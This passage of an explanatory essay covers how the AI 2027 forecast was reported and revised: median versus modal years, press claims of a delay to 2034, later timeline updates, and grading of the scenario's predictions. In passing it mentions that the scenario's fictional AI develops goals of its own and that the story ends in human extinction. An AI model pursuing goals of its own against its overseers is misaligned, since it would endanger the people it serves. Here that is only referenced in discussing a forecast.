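- Several attributed to Kokotajlo the dates that the website showed by default, which came from Lifland's inputs.

The last two errors made the change look like a seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034, when it was much smaller. If a forecast of "2028" means the middle of 2028, as the AI Futures Project assumed, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by three and a half. Both medians were still far earlier than they had once been. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave AI a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, which the team takes to mean a median of about 2070.

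The authors accepted some of the blame. They called the comparison "wrong, but tricky", because they had not reported their new modal year or their old medians "very prominently", and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. They also wrote to each publication. According to the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

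### The critics' reply

Critics answer that the obvious reading of the work was that it predicted 2027. The year is in the title, the story gives dates for its events, and the foreword presents the story as a best guess from people aiming at accuracy. The note about modal and median years came more than seven months after publication. Some critics also think a forecaster should build a story around the median, because most readers will assume the forecaster expects the year in the title.

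The critics are right about the title. Few readers know what a modal year is, and the authors have not always distinguished it from the median. In August 2026, Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team had tried to depict what they thought most likely, and added that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

The critics' argument excuses only part of the coverage. A reader could reasonably and correctly conclude from the title and the story that the authors thought 2027 was a likely year, but neither said that the world would end in April 2027. By January 2026 the foreword stated plainly that the medians had been later than 2027, so a reporter who opened the page could have avoided the worst comparison.

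The reports were also right that the authors had changed their minds. Both authors' median dates for AGI were years later than they had been nine months before. A headline saying that a forecaster had added two and a half years to his median would have been accurate, but a newspaper probably wouldn't have printed it.

### From 2034 back to 2027

The authors soon moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, dated 2 April 2026, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. They wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier still.

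But the January story continued to circulate. On 12 October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, since his median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Voss also presented the delay as current, although Kokotajlo had begun to reverse it six months earlier.

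The coverage does not seem to have shut the group out of public debate. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed the group's next essay, which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040, and described *AI 2027* as an essay that Vice President JD Vance had read. Axios had no need to treat the group as discredited, because AI was advancing quickly. In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were almost the only people who had overestimated the speed of AI progress, and only slightly. He estimated that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

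The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

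All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that would let a company replace all of its human researchers, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around the end of 2028. Newspapers had presented the group in January as having predicted too early, but by November its August forecast looked too late.

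The November post is subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The subtitle again names a year without a probability, but a miss would now damage the group's credibility more. In 2025 the group thought 2027 was the most likely of many possible years, but it now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive that year. Suppose "more likely than not" means 60%, and a rival gives the event a 2% chance. If 2027 passes without it and nobody has slowed development, a listener who initially trusted both equally should have only 29% confidence in the group, compared with 45% in the modal-year forecaster from the earlier example.

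The condition about a slowdown could also make the forecast impossible to score. Until August 2026 the group had not settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns, and some members had explicitly assumed none. The authors are now urging an industry-wide pause. If companies agree to one, 2027 may end without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, though people who remember only the subtitle will probably call it wrong.

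### Title, scenario and distribution

Readers could judge *AI 2027* by its title, its story or the probabilities its authors gave to different years, and any one of these could turn out to be accurate even if the others don't.

The year in the title *AI 2027* is the easiest date to call wrong. If the boundary effect applies to years, superintelligence in February 2028 would count as a miss, even though the forecast, made almost three years earlier, would have been remarkably close. A year in a title can also be misread. The year in the title of the group's next work, *AI 2040*, is a target for delaying superintelligence, but someone who saw only the two titles might think the forecast had moved by 13 years.

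The story, by contrast, was almost certain to be wrong in places. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, has only an 11% chance of getting them all right. Many details in *AI 2027* were less than 80% likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team put a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals its fictional AI develops, because any specific guess about them would be unlikely to be right.

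Writing a scenario one step at a time can also make its events happen too early. Suppose AI must pass through two stages, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking five. An author who always chooses the most likely next step will have AI complete both stages in two years, which has a 25% chance of being right. A total of three years is more likely, at 30%. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario period by period, but they may have avoided this problem, since they also gave 2027 as their modal year.

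One advantage of a detailed story over a bare date is that people can start grading it long before the final year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's figures with events and concluded in February that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, a speed at which something the story places 12 months ahead would take 16. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and listed some clear misses. The story had China merging its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the public was paying less attention to AI than predicted, at least according to the survey the team had chosen.

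The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave 75% or 84%. Still, "about three-quarters as fast as predicted" is a much fairer description of a forecast than "wrong". It describes how far off the forecast was, which is how people judged the hydrologist who said 40 cm.

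The distribution is the hardest of the three to fault, but the fewest people saw it. Specialists can even see Kokotajlo as cautious. In a discussion of *Broad timelines*, about whether forecasters should spread their probabilities over many years, one contributor cites his distribution as an example of a wide one. Newspapers presented the same views as certainty about 2027.

One case can't establish that the format caused the reaction in January 2026. *What 2026 Looks Like* also had a year in its title and got many things wrong, yet it earned Kokotajlo his reputation as a forecaster. It may have fared better because its title did not point to a single dramatic event, or because few people outside AI research read it. Reporters may also have been drawn to *AI 2027* by its scenario of human extinction, by Kokotajlo's fame, or by a mood of doubt about AGI, which eWeek described at the time.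 The team never published the same story under a title without a year, or with its median years on the first page, so nobody knows whether the headlines would have been less critical.
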